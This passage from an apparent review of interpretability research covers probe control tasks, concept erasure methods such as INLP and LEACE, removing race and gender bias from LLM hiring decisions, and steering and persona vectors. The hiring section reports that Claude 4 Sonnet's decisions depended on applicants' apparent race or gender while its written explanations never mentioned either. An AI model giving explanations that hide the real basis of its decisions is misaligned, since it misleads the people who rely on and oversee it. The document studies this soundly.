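*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests how much a probe can memorize by giving it a second task with no linguistic content. The paper assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same in every sentence, so "walk" might always be an adverb and "the" a number. The probe can learn this control task only by recognizing each word and remembering its tag. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

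They tested this on the first layer of ELMo, with about 40,000 training sentences. They compared a linear probe with an MLP, here a small separate network with one hidden layer:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger MLP is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on real tags, but it predicts nonsense tags almost as well, so its accuracy is little evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced accuracy on the real task. Dropout, the most popular way to limit a probe, did not reliably help.

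On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, an MLP reached 92.3 percent. It reached 93.0 percent on a control task that randomly assigned each word a target (itself, the first word of the sentence or the last) and kept that assignment in every sentence. The simplest probe reached only 89.0 percent on the real task, so some grammatical information may be stored in a form that a simple probe can't extract. Using only linear probes would avoid some false positives but could miss such information.

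Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2 percent) than on its second (96.6 percent). Earlier researchers had taken this pattern as a sign that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe relies on the identity of individual words, which are easier to recognize from the first layer because it is closer to the input.

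Other researchers objected to the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table solves it without learning any weights. The table returns the tag a word had in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. If 5 percent of the test words are new and the guess is right for 15 percent of them, the table scores 95.75 percent. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the probes were applied to a model with random weights. The control score therefore depends on the vectors as well as the probe, and a low selectivity may mean only that the vectors make words easy to recognize. Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as the baseline for probes in November 2026. The tasks remain an easy way to catch a probe that memorizes, even though selectivity isn't a clean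 measure of what a model represents.

### Predicting the properties of a raven

A related method from the word-vector years predicts many properties at once. Psychologists have asked people to list the properties of things (for example, a raven is a bird) and published the answers as *feature norms*. When a program could predict these properties from a word's vector, researchers often concluded that the vector contained them.

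Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction is not Explanation*, tested this conclusion with three sets of norms. McRae has 541 nouns and 2,526 features, and Buchanan has 4,436 words. Binder has ratings instead of lists, for example of how strongly a word is related to taste. In one control, they gave each word random features but kept the number of features per word. In another, they filled the whole table with random numbers. They also estimated a ceiling by giving the program the feature table itself as input. Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, report the same scores as part of a wider argument against common interpretability methods:

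| What the program predicts | McRae | Buchanan | Binder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real features | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Ceiling for real features | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Shuffled features | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Ceiling for shuffled features | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.59 |
| Random numbers | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The score for McRae and Buchanan is F1, which measures how well the program's top ten features match the word's list. Binder is scored by rank correlation, and a perfect score on either measure is 1.

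A McRae score of 0.25 is close to the ceiling, since even a program that starts from the answers gets only 0.27. The ceiling is low partly because 67 percent of the features belong to a single word, so a program can't learn them from other words. Because each set of norms has its own ceiling, comparing raw scores between two sets is misleading.

Abdelhalim and colleagues go further and write that shuffled features "reached nearly the same scores as the original system", but in their own table shuffling lowers the McRae score from 0.25 to 0.10, a loss of 60 percent, and the losses on the other two sets are similar. The 2025 paper more defensibly compared the score for shuffled features with the ceiling for shuffled features. Even by that standard the real features do better. On McRae they reach 93 percent of their ceiling, compared with 77 percent for shuffled features. On Binder the figures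 are 82 and 51 percent.

The program's score of 0.10 on shuffled features is still surprisingly high, since picking ten of McRae's features at random would score about 0.005. If the shuffled features were evenly random, no program could do better than that on words it hadn't seen, so the 0.10 probably comes from a regularity that survived the shuffling. For example, if some features remained more common than others, a program could predict the common ones for every word. That would be a flaw in the control, and wouldn't show that the vectors contain random facts.

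Another experiment replaced only the categories with false ones. For "raven", "bird", "animal" and "scavenger" might become "fruit", "musical instrument" and "building". The score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23, which Abdelhalim and colleagues take as a sign that the method is insensitive to meaning. But words in McRae have 13.4 features on average, and all features other than categories stayed correct. Because the score is an average over all features, it could fall this little even if the method predicted none of the false categories. A separate score for the categories would have been more informative.

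The most damaging result came from a test on the Binder norms, in which Herasimchyk and colleagues replaced each rating with the difference in length between two words. For example, "dog" on the scale "taste" got a 2, because the words have three and five letters. The program predicted these numbers with a correlation of 0.71, almost as high as the 0.74 for real ratings. They suspect the many ties in the fake ratings inflate the correlation. Real and fake ratings differed much more on another measure, the share of a word's ten nearest neighbours in the norms that are also its neighbours in the predictions. This share was 0.56 for real ratings, 0.30 for word lengths and 0.19 for shuffled ratings. Herasimchyk and colleagues conclude that the method detects which words resemble each other but can't establish which properties make them similar.

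All these vectors come from BERT's input layer, before any attention or MLP has processed them, so they are static, like the word vectors the method was made for. The experiments don't show whether deeper layers of a language model represent such properties.

Abdelhalim and colleagues' other target, attention maps, does involve the deeper layers. These maps show how much weight each head gives to every pair of tokens, and researchers often read a strong link from "Labradoodle" to "dog" as a sign that the head represents the relation between a breed and its species. But the maps still looked linguistically plausible after Abdelhalim and colleagues shuffled the token vectors, swapped positions or added noise to the attention scores. A map that looks equally convincing with scrambled input is poor evidence for such a relation, just as a probe is poor evidence if it predicts random labels equally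 well. They also argue that a position in a deep layer no longer stands for its original token, because the cosine between the activation and the token's input vector falls substantially by the middle layers. They give no figures for either result, and a falling cosine is weak support because a few dominant dimensions can lower it even if information about the token is still there.

### Subtracting a gender direction

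A researcher can also delete a concept instead of detecting it. This is useful to a company that doesn't want its software to use a person's gender.

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, took their title from an analogy that Google's word2vec table produced. To find the gender direction, they subtracted the vectors in ten pairs such as "she" and "he", "her" and "his", and "Mary" and "John". The ten differences were not parallel, partly because words like "man" have several uses, but one direction explained most of their variance. They called this direction g, with length 1, and removed it from a word vector w:

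w′ = w − (w · g) g

The dot product w · g measures how far the word lies along the gender direction, and the formula subtracts that much. They then rescaled w′ to length 1. They applied this only to words that should be neutral, because words like "mother" and "king" would lose part of their meaning. A classifier trained on a list of 218 gendered words found 6,449 gendered words among the table's 3 million entries. They then adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that each neutral word was equally close to both. This can remove a useful distinction, since only "grandfather" is also a verb, as in grandfathering a regulation.

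A majority of ten crowd workers judged 19 percent of the table's top 150 she–he analogies to be stereotypes before the change, and 6 percent after it. The completion of "he is to doctor as she is to" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Accuracy on a standard set of analogy questions stayed at 57.0 percent, so the vectors seemed as useful as before.

Three years later, Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that most of the bias was still there. They took the 5,000 words that leaned most towards "she" or "he" in the original vectors and trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of them to separate the two groups. It classified the other 4,000 with 98.25 percent accuracy using the original vectors and 88.88 percent using the corrected ones. Clustering the corrected vectors of the 1,000 most biased words into two groups, without any labels, recovered their original gender association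 with 92.5 percent accuracy. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

An example with two numbers per word shows how this can happen. The first number is the position along the gender direction:

| | Original vector | After removing the gender direction |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (22, 4) | (0, 4) |
| receptionist | (10, 20) | (0, 20) |
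| captain | (−19, −8) | (0, −8) |
| architect | (−13, −16) | (0, −16) |

The second number might reflect something like indoor service work. In this table, it is positive for the words associated with women and negative for the others, so a classifier can use it instead of gender. The subtraction also changes little in the real table. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured an average absolute cosine of 0.08 between 327 occupations and the gender direction. A word with that cosine loses only 0.6 percent of its squared length, and its distances to other words stay almost the same.

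### Repeated removal

One remedy is to let a classifier find the directions instead of choosing them by hand. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a procedure called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the unwanted property from the vectors.
2. Remove the direction the classifier relies on from every vector, using the same subtraction as above.
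3. Train a new classifier on the result, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than guessing the most common label.

For a property with two values, each round removes one dimension. After ten rounds on GloVe vectors, a linear classifier could tell female-associated from male-associated words with only 54.4 percent accuracy, compared with 80.7 percent after removing ten hand-picked directions, including "she" minus "he". After 35 rounds, accuracy was 49.3 percent, no better than chance, and the association between names and stereotypes was no longer significant in three WEAT tests.

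A small MLP could still recover the gender association with 85.0 percent accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues expected this, because the procedure removes only what a linear classifier can find. Many of a word's neighbours also still shared its original gender association. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that the procedure does not protect against nonlinear classifiers and may fail on data that differ from the training sample.

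INLP also removes more than it needs to. To hide gender in BERT's vectors for short biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues trained 300 classifiers, and the accuracy of predicting people's professions from the vectors fell from 80.9 to 75.2 percent. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single well-chosen subtraction hides gender from linear classifiers about as well as many rounds of INLP. The extra rounds improved some bias scores, but removing random directions gave a similar improvement, so the extra rounds were probably not removing subtler forms of gender bias.

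### When a linear classifier can only guess

*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, explains why one subtraction can be enough to stop linear classifiers from detecting a concept. It proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if all groups have the same average vector.

This is because a linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average vector. If women and men have the same average vector, they get the same average score. The classifier could still score individuals differently, but this can't lower its average loss. The usual loss functions are convex, so a high score for the wrong person adds at least as much loss as a high score for the right person removes. If the average vectors differ, however, some linear classifier can use the difference to lower its loss.

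In the example above, "nurse" and "receptionist" have the average (16, 12), and "captain" and "architect" have (−16, −12). Removing the first number leaves averages of (0, 12) and (0, −12), which still differ. To make them equal, we have to remove the direction that connects the two averages, (4, 3). The vectors become

nurse (6, −8), receptionist (−6, 8), captain (−3, 4), architect (3, −4)

and both averages are now (0, 0). INLP needs many rounds on real vectors because a classifier's direction usually isn't the one that connects the averages.

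In general, there are many ways to make the averages equal, and LEACE finds the one that changes the vectors least:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all vectors. W rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part along which the groups' averages differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula subtracts the result from the original vector. It needs only averages and covariances, so we can calculate it directly without training classifiers.

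The four words illustrate two of the guarantee's limits. They now lie on one line, with "nurse" and "receptionist" at a distance of 10 from the centre and "captain" and "architect" at a distance of 5. A nonlinear classifier can separate the two pairs perfectly by checking whether a word is further than 7 from the centre. An MLP inside a transformer could in principle compute such a rule. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the vectors, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

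The guarantee also applies to the average loss, not to accuracy. A cut at 7 puts "receptionist" alone on one side and classifies three of the four words correctly. A probe trained in the usual way wouldn't find this cut, because training minimizes the loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about a common measure of how well a score ranks pairs of examples.

Men and women may also have the same average vector across all biographies but different averages among nurses, so a classifier trained only on nurses' biographies can still recover gender. Ravfogel and colleagues had noticed this and trained each classifier on a single profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* likewise distinguishes equal averages over a whole dataset from equal averages within each group that matters for the task. An engineer who wants fair decisions among nurses therefore needs to check the averages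 within that profession.

After LEACE edited the vectors for the biographies, a classifier's accuracy in predicting professions fell from 79.3 to 77.3 percent, and the gap between men and women in how often it recognized the right profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers retrained the classifier on the edited vectors, the gap rose to 0.158, even though no linear classifier could predict gender from those vectors across the dataset.

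### A language model without parts of speech

Removing a concept from a language model can show whether the model's predictions depend on it, which a probe can't show. In BERT, linear probes for parts of speech work best in the earlier layers. *LEACE* erased parts of speech from one layer at a time and let the model continue. Erasing them before layer 8 barely harmed BERT's predictions, and erasing them at layer 11 harmed the predictions most. Erasing a concept therefore doesn't necessarily do the most harm in the layer where the concept is easiest to read.

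The result also depended on the method. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, but its 20 rounds removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, whereas LEACE removed 17. A model that loses almost half its dimensions may fail for reasons unrelated to grammar.

Because LEACE makes such small edits, it can erase a concept from every layer. The researchers started at the first layer and computed each later edit only after applying the earlier ones. An edit changes all the activations after it, so edits calculated on the original model might leave some of the concept behind. They measured how many bits the model needs per byte of text, where fewer means better predictions:

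| What the researchers removed | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Parts of speech, with LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 3.57 |
| Parts of speech, with an older method | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 4.17 |

Removing the directions that encode parts of speech made every model much worse, while removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect. This control plays the same role as random labels do for a probe, but it is fairly lenient. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a few random directions contain very little of what a model uses, while the directions that separate nouns from verbs may also carry a lot of other information.

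The size of the effect is therefore uncertain. The older method's estimate for LLaMA 7B was roughly double the newer method's, and *LEACE* attributes the difference to collateral damage. The LEACE method probably causes some too. After the edit, Pythia 6.9B needed 3.57 bits per byte, while a predictor that uses only token frequencies needs 2.66 on Pythia's text. Losing grammatical categories alone shouldn't make a model worse than that predictor.

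A model may still use a concept even if removing it has no effect. The model might rely on a nonlinear form of the concept that survives the edit. Or, if the researcher edited only one layer, a later layer might reconstruct the concept from the surrounding words.

### Race and gender in hiring decisions

The oldest of these removal methods works on much larger models with only small changes. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models whether to interview job applicants. They presented each of 111 real information technology résumés under different names, such as Tamika Williams and Todd Baker, to suggest the applicant's race (Black or White) and gender (female or male). They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between two groups with identical résumés.

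The models showed almost no bias when given a simple prompt that included a warning against discrimination, but bias appeared when Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over White and female over male applicants, even after the researchers deleted all language about diversity from Meta's text. When Claude 4 Sonnet wrote out its reasoning, its decisions on 63 résumés depended on the applicant's apparent race or gender, but none of its explanations mentioned either.

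To edit a model, one needs access to its activations, so the next step covered four open models, Mistral Small 24B, Gemma 2 27B and two sizes of Gemma 3. Karvonen and Marks computed a race direction and a gender direction at every layer. They averaged the activations for each group, subtracted one average from the other, divided each dimension by its standard deviation and scaled the result to length 1. While the model read an application, they changed the activation v at every token and layer:

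v′ = v − Σ (v · u − m) u, summed over the race and gender directions u

This is Bolukbasi and colleagues' subtraction, except that it sets each activation's value along the race direction to m, the midpoint between the two groups' averages, instead of to zero. If Black applicants average 3 and White applicants average 1, m is 2, and an activation at 3.4 moves to 2. Setting the value to zero worked for two of the models, but the Gemma 3 models could no longer give valid answers, perhaps because their activations are unusually large.

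The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 percentage point in most cases and less than 2.5 points in all of them, succeeding where written instructions had failed. This shows that the biased decisions depended on something along these directions.

Karvonen and Marks also tested whether a direction still works on different data. They computed the directions from short descriptions of decisions about people, written by a language model, and then applied them to real résumés with long company texts. They did this because Nguyen and Tan had reported earlier in 2025 that removing a set of race-related directions from Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B cut bias by about half but didn't generalize well to prompts with a different template. The two studies used different models and different ways of finding the directions, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

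Karvonen and Marks also tested a subtler signal of race by replacing the names with a mention of an alumni network from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models again favoured one group, and the edit again reduced the gap to a low level, even though the directions came from data that indicated race through names or explicit statements. A college also suggests prestige and region, but the reduction from editing the race direction is good evidence that the models had inferred race, which deleting names from applications would not have prevented.

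The edit had side effects. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and the share of all applicants whom the model would interview when the prompt included realistic details:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interviewed before | Interviewed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
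| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias, but this can't explain the whole 13.5-point increase for Gemma 3 12B. The largest gap between groups that they report for these averages is 12 points. If the two groups are equally large, raising the lower group's rate to match the higher one adds only 6 points to the overall rate. The edit must also have made this model more lenient towards applicants in general, which a test that measured only the gap between groups would have missed.

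## Intervention experiments: adding a vector, and moving it to another model

Subtracting a direction tests whether a model's behavior depends on it, and adding one tests whether it is enough to change that behavior. Analogy arithmetic on word vectors is the oldest form of the second test, but it works much better for some relations than for others. GloVe's accuracy is 75 percent on one analogy set but under 30 percent on BATS, which covers more kinds of relations. In a static table, the arithmetic also produces only a point near some word. A transformer's later layers process whatever vector they receive, so a researcher can add a vector to an activation and observe the effect on the text the model writes.

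### From Warsaw to Beijing

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found a close parallel to word-vector analogies inside transformers. They asked GPT-2 Medium, a model with 24 layers, for the capital of Poland, and decoded the running vector into words after each layer. For several layers the top word was "Poland", and at layer 19 it changed to "Warsaw". The MLP in that layer caused the change by adding its output, a vector *o*. If *o* means something like "go from a country to its capital", it should also work for other countries:

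China + o ≈ Beijing

To test this, they wrote texts that don't hint at capitals, such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The model would normally continue this example with "China", but when they replaced the outputs of the last six MLPs with *o*, it predicted "Beijing".

They did the same for capitalizing a word and for putting a verb in the past tense. The right word became the model's top prediction in 53.5 percent of cases for capitalizing, 21.3 percent for capital cities and 7.8 percent for the past tense. These rates are modest, but the right word usually moved up even when it didn't come first. The average rank of the right city rose from about 10th to 3rd. The vector had no real effect in about 37 percent of cases with countries, and sometimes the model output the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia, which suggests that *o* partly promotes cities in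 general. Subtracting the capitalizing vector had the reverse effect and made the model output the word in lower case.

Merullo and colleagues studied models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters, but they transplanted vectors only in GPT-2 Medium and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. In GPT-J, the transplants worked well for capitalizing but only weakly for the other two tasks. Two other findings, the switch from the subject to the answer partway through the layers and the role of the MLPs, cover the full range of models. The model relies on its MLPs to recall an answer that isn't in the prompt, but attention can copy one that is. Removing 24 MLPs from BLOOM, the largest model, cut accuracy by 73 percent when the model had to capitalize a colour word from the prompt, but by only 17 percent when it could copy the word unchanged.

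The mechanism also seems limited to one-to-one relations, where word-vector analogies work best too. The relation between countries and their official languages isn't one-to-one, because many countries share Spanish. For this relation and two similar ones, GPT-2 Medium never brought the subject to the top before the answer. It still answered 71 percent of the language questions correctly, so it must produce those answers in another way. Being one-to-one isn't sufficient either, since the results for noun plurals were mostly negative.

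In *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved that ordinary training can produce this kind of addition in a simplified transformer. They also found that a transformer can work out the difference vector from examples in the prompt, an advantage over word2vec, where the user has to supply it. After examples of countries with their national symbols, the transformer should continue "China" with "panda", and after examples of countries with their national flowers, it should continue "China" with "peony". The proof covers only one-token answers and assumes that tasks and words already have perpendicular directions, so it doesn't explain where those directions come from.

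### Fillers and roles

Analogies between sentences, unlike those between single words, depend on word order. If a sentence's vector were the sum of its words' vectors, "the actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor" would have the same vector. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that models store each word, called a filler, in combination with its role, such as subject or object. In their account, fillers and roles each have a vector, and the model combines a filler with its role by multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other.

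For example, let the fillers be actor (1, 2), chef (3, 1) and pilot (0, 4), and let the roles be subject (1, 0) and object (0, 1). The subject then fills the first two places of the sentence's vector and the object the last two:

| Sentence | Vector |
|---|---|
| The actor will see the chef | (1, 2, 3, 1) |
| The chef will see the actor | (3, 1, 1, 2) |
| The pilot will see the chef | (0, 4, 3, 1) |

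Going from the first sentence to the third adds the vector (−1, 2, 0, 0). Adding the same vector replaces an actor with a pilot in any sentence where the actor is the subject, because the rest of the sentence cancels in the subtraction. If the actor is the object, the required vector is (0, 0, −1, 2), which is perpendicular to the first. So a vector that replaces a word in one role may not replace the same word in another.

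Zhang and McCoy found that 99.2 percent of such analogies held in small networks trained to copy or reverse sequences of numbers. Their test was stricter than the original one for word vectors because they didn't exclude the vectors in the question from the possible answers. They then fitted the formula to three language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters, and it explained more than 60 percent of the variance in the activations at the end of a sentence.

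Zhang and McCoy also tested whether the models use this structure. To make a model continue as if the subject were "linguist" instead of "actor", researchers normally copy an activation from a run on the sentence with "linguist". Zhang and McCoy instead calculated the change from their formula, and the effects on the output were almost identical to those of copying (a correlation above 0.999 in each model). All their sentences followed one template, with 77 occupations and 5 verbs, and they specified the roles by hand. It is not yet known whether the formula works as well for ordinary text, where the roles are harder to list.

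### Making a steering vector

A steering vector usually changes a general property of the output, such as its tone. To make a model more cheerful, a researcher can have it answer the same questions once cheerfully and once gloomily, and record its activations at one layer. The steering vector z is the difference between the two averages:

z = mean activation for cheerful answers − mean activation for gloomy answers

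The researcher then removes the instructions about tone and adds the vector while the model writes:

h′ = h + α z

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α makes the answers gloomier. If the averages are (5, 1) and (1, 3), their difference z is (4, −2). With α = 0.5, adding αz changes an activation of (2, 2) to (4, 1).

This calculation is much like the one for the gender direction in word vectors. Averaging over many questions removes their topics, but z will contain anything else that differs between the two groups. If the cheerful answers are also shorter, the vector may shorten the model's answers. *VSPO* (2026) traces the method to two earlier ones, Activation Addition and Contrastive Activation Addition, and notes that results can depend heavily on the layer, the strength and how the researcher builds the vector.

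### Steering against prompting

Asking a model to be cheerful is simpler than editing its activations, so steering needs some advantage to be worth the extra work. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each concept, they generated 144 example texts, half of them about the concept. They then tested whether each method could make the model bring the concept into its answers to unrelated instructions.

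Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5. An answer with 0 points on any criterion scores 0, so a model that talks about the bridge but ignores the question gets nothing. Wu and colleagues also tested how well the methods detect a concept in a text, measured from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection:

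| Method | Detecting the concept | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

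Prompting clearly scored highest, and the difference between averages, the standard recipe for a steering vector, scored about a quarter as high. The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting a concept and among the worst for steering, which agrees with Yao and colleagues' theoretical argument that a good probe isn't automatically a good steering vector. The detection scores are not very informative, because counting words, without looking at the model, did almost as well as the best methods.

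The concepts came from automatic labels for a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large dictionary of directions without being told what to look for. These labels often describe particular words, so the benchmark doesn't show how well steering works for something like honesty. Sparse autoencoders also scored low partly because of how Wu and colleagues chose directions from the dictionary. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) nearly tripled the score by choosing directions for their effect on the model's output. In *Steering LLMs?* (2026), Jørgensen and Hansen labelled the directions using tagged posts from Stack Exchange forums, chose a separate strength for each and came close to LoRA, though prompting still scored higher.

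### Persona vectors

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic automated the method for personality traits such as evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a tendency to make things up. The user describes a trait in words, and a language model writes five instructions that encourage it, five that discourage it, and 40 questions, half of them for testing. The model under study answers the other 20 questions ten times under each instruction, giving 1,000 answers of each kind. The program discards incoherent answers and those that didn't follow the instruction, then subtracts the average activations for the discouraging instructions from those for the encouraging ones to get a *persona vector*.

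The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers can add the vector to strengthen a trait, subtract it to weaken the trait, or measure how far a model's activations lie along it to detect a change in personality.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compared persona vectors with prompting on three models. They adjusted the strength until the steered answers were as coherent as those from a prompt, then scored how strongly the answers showed the trait, from 0 to 100. The table gives averages for the three traits above:

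| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Persona vector at one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained vectors at every layer, constant strength | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained vectors at every layer, varying strength | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

The last two methods imitate a prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte ran a model on the same answer with and without an instruction such as "be sycophantic" and subtracted the activations at every token. This gives the vector that the instruction effectively adds. It was large at some tokens and almost zero at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector is the same everywhere. They therefore let the strength depend on the activation:

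h′ = h + α · max(0, w · h + b) · z

They trained w, b and z for each layer to reproduce the effect of the instruction. On AxBench, this method scored higher than prompting for both Gemma models, with 0.871 against 0.731 for the smaller and 1.120 against 1.075 for the larger. Most of the improvement seems to come from training a vector for every layer, since constant strengths did nearly as well (0.783 and 1.053).

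The method was less successful with instructions about format, such as using a certain number of sections, and did not consistently beat prompting. But adding steering to a prompt can help. Gemma 2 9B followed 85.7 percent of the format instructions with a prompt alone and 93.1 percent when the researchers also steered it at one layer.

### Side effects

The AxBench score covers fluency and instruction following, but a steering vector can also change a model's knowledge, reasoning or safety. In October 2026, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on 15 measures. For Gemma 2 2B, the table shows the gain in the concept score and the losses in relevance and fluency, each on a scale from 0 to 2. The last column shows how much of the overall improvement remained when the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English:

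| Method | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss | Kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's method, every layer | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| Difference between averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

Heyman and Vandeputte's method gets more of the concept into the answers than prompting does, but it also makes them much less relevant. Yang and colleagues averaged eleven side effects with equal weight, and by that measure every activation steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also did more damage. Someone who needs a very strong effect may still accept the damage, and a different weighting could favour another method.

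Some of the side effects come from overlap between concepts. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved a model's scores on unrelated tests, and that these gains disappeared or turned into losses when they reversed the vector. A general disturbance would have done similar harm in both directions. In *PERSONA* (2026), a vector that raised a model's score for nervousness by 83.8 points also raised its score for carelessness by 15.4. The paper calls this steering highly targeted, but it may not be targeted enough for a developer who wants a character to be nervous but not careless.

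*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) found that persona vectors also overlap with a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. The researchers tested a method that adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning, so that the model needs to learn less of the trait to fit the training examples. Fine-tuning on examples of a trait raised its frequency from 4–34 percent to 89–100 percent, and the method prevented only part of this increase. The method mostly made the models safer in other ways, but not for sycophancy in Llama. The results come from single runs. Subtracting a vector from the original models, without fine-tuning, usually reduced the trait's frequency to below 6 percent and kept the answers coherent. But when the researchers tried to stop Llama from making things up, the coherence score fell to 40 percent at the highest strength they report.

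### What a successful intervention proves

If adding a vector changes a model's behaviour and adding random vectors of the same length does not, the later layers respond to that vector's direction. A probe can't show this. But the model may not rely on that direction when it runs without the intervention.

Heyman and Vandeputte measured how closely steering matches the effect of a prompt inside Llama 3.2 3B. Adding a constant vector at one layer left that layer's activations further from those produced by a sycophancy prompt than adding nothing did. Later layers partly corrected this. A vector can therefore produce the desired behaviour through unusual activations. Steering with the vectors they had trained at every layer, with varying strength, was much closer to the model's normal processing. From layer 10 onwards, these vectors matched the effect of a prompt better than another prompt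 with the same meaning did.

A failed intervention is also hard to interpret. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that extracting persona vectors for many traits gave no usable direction for some of them. The researchers could still recover one of these directions from a fine-tuned variant of the same model. The standard procedure needs examples of the model acting out the trait when told to, which a model trained to refuse may not provide.

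### Mapping one space onto another

Moving a vector between unrelated models takes an extra step, because the same position in two vectors means different things in different models. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever's translation matrix from 2013 solves a similar problem for two languages. If x_i and y_i are the vectors for a word and its translation, it is the matrix W that minimizes

Σ |W x_i − y_i|²

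Later researchers often also required W to be a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection:

Wᵀ W = I

A rotation leaves all lengths and angles unchanged, so it can't distort the space to fit a small dictionary. It works only if the two spaces already have almost the same shape. If two words have a cosine of 0.8 in one language and their translations have a cosine of 0.5 in the other, no rotation can map both words exactly onto their translations. Such mismatches are more common between distant languages. Even the 2013 method, which wasn't restricted to rotations, was less accurate between English and Vietnamese than between English and Spanish.

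Researchers can map one language model onto another without a dictionary, because both models can read the same texts. In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) mapped a set of labelled directions from Gemma 2 2B, with labels such as "chess" and "dreams", into other models. They fitted each map on 500,000 texts. Of the five methods they compared, rotation worked best, both for finding the parts of a model that respond to a concept and for steering. In Llama 3.1 8B, the parts they found for "chess" responded most strongly to passages about chess games and chess programs, although nobody had labelled any of that model's directions.

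### Three tools and 110 pairs of models

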